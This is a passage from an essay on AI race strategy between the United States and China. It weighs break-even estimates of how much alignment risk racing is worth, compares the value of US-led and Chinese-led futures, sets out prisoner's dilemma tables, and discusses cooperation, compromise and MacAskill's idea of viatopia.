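Even a small risk of war can matter more than the lead. Suppose racing adds a 3 per cent chance of a war that destroys all the value of the future. The loss of alignment that A can accept then falls from 3.1 points to 0.7 when the two futures are worth 0.12 and 0.08, but only from 12.2 to 10.1 when they are worth 0.19 and 0.01. Most wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, so the chance of war would have to be higher than 3 per cent to have the same effect.

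B might also respond by speeding up. If there is an even chance that it does so and cancels A's gain, the acceptable losses halve to about 1.6 and 6.6 points, not counting any effect of B's haste on safety. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could prompt China to start racing.

The case for better futures also implies that a hurried victory may be worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that reckless development could lock in certain values and leave a "mistopia", MacAskill's word for a world that is permanently worse than it could have been. In the break-even calculation, lowering the value of both actors' futures by 3 per cent does exactly as much harm as a 3 per cent chance of a war that leaves nothing of value. A loss of that size seems easy to incur if haste means deciding how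 to treat digital minds or who owns space without much thought. The belief that good futures are hard to reach seemed to favour racing, but it is therefore also a reason to go slowly.

### Is an American future worth more than a Chinese one?

People who want the United States to win the AI race usually assume that a US-led future would be better. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online essay from April 2025, asks whether anyone has written a justification for this assumption. Its author, a citizen of neither country, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen in a world run by either country's AI, and doesn't find it obvious which country to support.

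OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, gives a justification based on the idea that a good future can still fall far short of the best one. He thinks some common complaints about the Chinese Communist Party matter less over the long run than they seem to. For instance, an unassailable government might have less need to police speech, and AI might prevent the worst blunders of central planning. He tentatively expects people in a Chinese-led future to have fairly high welfare. But he thinks the best futures need moral ideas nobody has had yet, and that a pluralistic, liberal society is more likely to find and accept them. He therefore thinks a Chinese-led future would be pretty good but miss most of the possible value.

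OscarD blames China's system of government rather than its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more pluralistic. That seems right, but it makes his conclusion depend on the United States staying liberal. Wei Dai replied that he doubted the Western model of government would survive AGI, wherever AGI was built. He also argued that the belief that some behaviour deserves eternal divine punishment is far more common in the West than in China, and that the ratio is larger than for the utilitarian and animal-friendly views OscarD favours. Dai was torn and thought he might slightly prefer the Chinese-led future, though he considered both incredibly risky.

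Another commenter, David Althaus, had survey evidence on eternal punishment that pointed the other way. Among more than a thousand respondents in several countries, about 16 to 19 per cent of the Chinese and 10 to 14 per cent of the Americans consistently endorsed extreme punishment that lasts forever. Respondents could agree, for example, that if hell didn't exist, we should create it. Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, replied that random answers would rarely have met its definition of consistent endorsement. Even if the gap is real, the public's views may differ from those of whoever ends up controlling the AI. The American figure is alarming by itself, because a small chance of a future with deliberate torture could outweigh a modest advantage in pluralism.

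Another participant in the discussion argued that a party that is at least nominally communist would be more likely to share the wealth from AI than the owners of American companies. None of these arguments includes an estimate of how large the difference between the two futures is, which the break-even rule requires. OscarD's argument is reasonable support for the claim that the American future has the higher expected value, but much weaker support for a difference as large as the one between 0.19 and 0.01.

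He doesn't use it to argue for cutting safety, either. He supports denying China computing power, and hopes that a large lead would let the United States slow down when it mattered. A country that is a year ahead can accept a three-month pause more easily than one that is a month ahead. On this plan, a lead might raise both A's chance of winning and the chance of alignment, so there would be no trade-off between them. The plan works only if the leader does pause and the restrictions don't provoke China into trying harder.

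### What rivals could gain by holding back

Each side in a race may think its own future is the better one. Suppose two sides start with equal chances of winning, each side that races lowers the chance of alignment by 5 percentage points, and a side racing alone raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The table shows the expected value of the future by one side's standards. The other side faces the same situation by its own standards.

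| Value of own future and of the rival's | Neither races | Races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 and 0.01 | 0.0800 | 0.0885 | 0.0615 | 0.0700 |
| 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.0800 | 0.0780 | 0.0720 | 0.0700 |

If each side values its own future at 0.19 and its rival's at 0.01, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both do worse than if neither had. Neither has a reason to race when the values are 0.12 and 0.08, even if the other is racing. Whether rivals face a dilemma can therefore depend on how little they value each other's futures. Persuading each side that the other's victory would be acceptable might do as much to prevent a race as a treaty would.

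Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of 3 for each side if neither races, 4 for racing alone, 0 for being left behind and 1 for each if both race. With these payoffs, racing is still better whatever the other side does. Their case against racing depends on the claim that each side can influence what the other does. Holding back is then better only if racing would raise the chance that the rival races by more than about 33 percentage points. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, and they set aside the possibility that a catastrophe would be worse than losing. If mutual racing were worth less than being left behind, holding back would be better even against a rival certain to race.

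Some people would cooperate even if they had no influence over their rivals. Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, considers altruists who try to change society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals. He thinks this is unlikely to be a reasonable goal, mainly because success wouldn't be particularly desirable. *Considerations for growing the pie*, an online essay that quotes him at length, applies his reasoning to power-seeking in general. People with different values can each spend their resources on enlarging the total or on enlarging their own share of it, and all of them would prefer a world where everyone worked on enlarging the total.

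Christiano supports this with a thought experiment about a prisoner's dilemma. Most people would cooperate with a perfect copy of themselves created a second ago, since the copy will presumably make the same choice. He asks how long the copy must live its own life before betraying it makes sense. If there is no obvious point, perhaps we should often cooperate with people who merely reason somewhat as we do. He says he would often cooperate even with no realistic hope that the other side would cooperate in return.

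He also appeals to the veil of ignorance, which means choosing as if you didn't know which person you would be. In the example with values of 0.19 and 0.01, a side that races alone gains 0.0085 by its own standards, and its rival loses 0.0185 by the rival's standards. Someone who didn't know which side they would be on would want neither side to race. This is a good reason for restraint between people who accept the same principle, but it is less useful to a government that doubts its rival has ever reasoned this way.

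A bargain doesn't require that much trust in the other side's philosophy. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. He suggests promoting tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance to make such deals easier. In the example, the sides could agree to split the universe's resources equally and use the time they save to raise the chance of alignment from 80 to 90 per cent. On a linear view, that is worth 0.09 to each, slightly more than either could get by racing alone. But each side would find it hard to check that the other keeps its promise.

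### Would you stay the person who deserved to win?

Even someone with no rivals would have reasons to distrust their own plan to gain power for good ends. They might give in to the temptation to use the power for themselves, or stop caring about their original aims. Their judgement might decline because nobody around them dared to disagree. They might also be wrong about their own motives. Forethought suggests that evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believe they would use power well, but who serve their own interests once they have it.

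Someone who gathers power in order to do good behaves much like someone who gathers it for other reasons. Other people can't see the difference in motive, so they tend to distrust both. People also tend to help projects they want to succeed and resist those that take something from them. This is a practical argument against seeking power, even for someone whose motives are good.

*Considerations for growing the pie* adds that other people's considered values might matter in themselves, and that it is wiser to see your friends as equals who could be wrong than as champions of the truth. But it allows for some self-defence, since people have an "obligation not to be eaten". One commenter was more suspicious because, in their experience, the people who end up with most of the pie are often those who persuaded everyone else to grow it. The commenter recommended arrangements that prevent this,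 such as cooperatives, and free-software licences that stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who built it.

MacAskill agrees that these arguments against gaining influence are not decisive. The movements for abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights spent decades building influence, and well-meaning people can be too trusting of bad actors. He prefers ways of gaining influence that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public. He would also rather empower others than himself. For AI, that could mean having several countries build superintelligence together, or strengthening countries other than the leader. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, which should give them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. Building more chip factories and data centres in democratic countries would add to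 that bargaining power.

These measures would help prevent one country from controlling everything, but they could also give more participants a reason to hurry. MacAskill thinks the United States and China might both be willing to hold back if one of them pledged to do so first, because almost nobody wants explosively fast growth.

### Aiming for a place to choose from

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an online essay, accepts that whoever steers the development of AI will be tempted to impose their own values. It still recommends that they act, by finding a good process for deciding what the long-term future should look like and handing the choice to that process instead of making it themselves.

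MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) develops a similar idea. Viatopia is a state from which society could steer itself towards a near-best future. MacAskill compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life, or to high ground for lost travellers. One version of it is the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Ord in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what a flourishing society would be.

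MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, the equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many options open and letting better arguments win over time.

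Rivals should find it easier to agree on the primary goods than on a final destination, because those goods are useful to all of them. The other conditions are harder for them to accept. A government that is certain of its values gains nothing, by its own standards, from keeping open options it would never choose. A government could also argue for racing on the grounds that only its own side would build a viatopia. Outsiders can examine that claim more easily than a claim about which values are ultimately correct, because it is about institutions.

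Some people would rather not aim for a particular future. Rafael, the reader who asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim for a target they will probably miss, compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters. He accepted that near-best futures are rare, but thought the priority should be to improve the ship so that it reliably moves somewhere better.

Moorhouse took seriously the worry that the plan most likely to produce a great future might be a bad plan overall. His example was centralising power massively and hoping that whoever held it made the right decisions. Suppose such a plan raised the chance of a future worth 1 from 5 to 8 per cent, but cut the value of every other future from 0.05 to 0.01. The expected value would fall from 0.098 to 0.089. Moorhouse added that even a gamble with the highest expected value might be wrong to take. He also said that concentrated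 power looks bad whether people aim for a great future or just try to improve on the likely one.

Viatopia is close to what Rafael wants, because it mostly describes a better ship. MacAskill contrasts it with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger plan. The philosopher Karl Popper had earlier called this piecemeal engineering, and recommended it because people who tried to build a perfect society had so often done terrible things. MacAskill shares that distrust of utopias, but thinks superintelligence will bring too many huge problems at once for people to manage without some way of ranking them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or to slow down and become wiser and safer first.

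This is a good objection to having no plan, but viatopia doesn't yet include the ranking. Forethought lists both material abundance and very low catastrophic risk without saying how much of one a society should give up for the other, and a government deciding whether to race would have to settle that.
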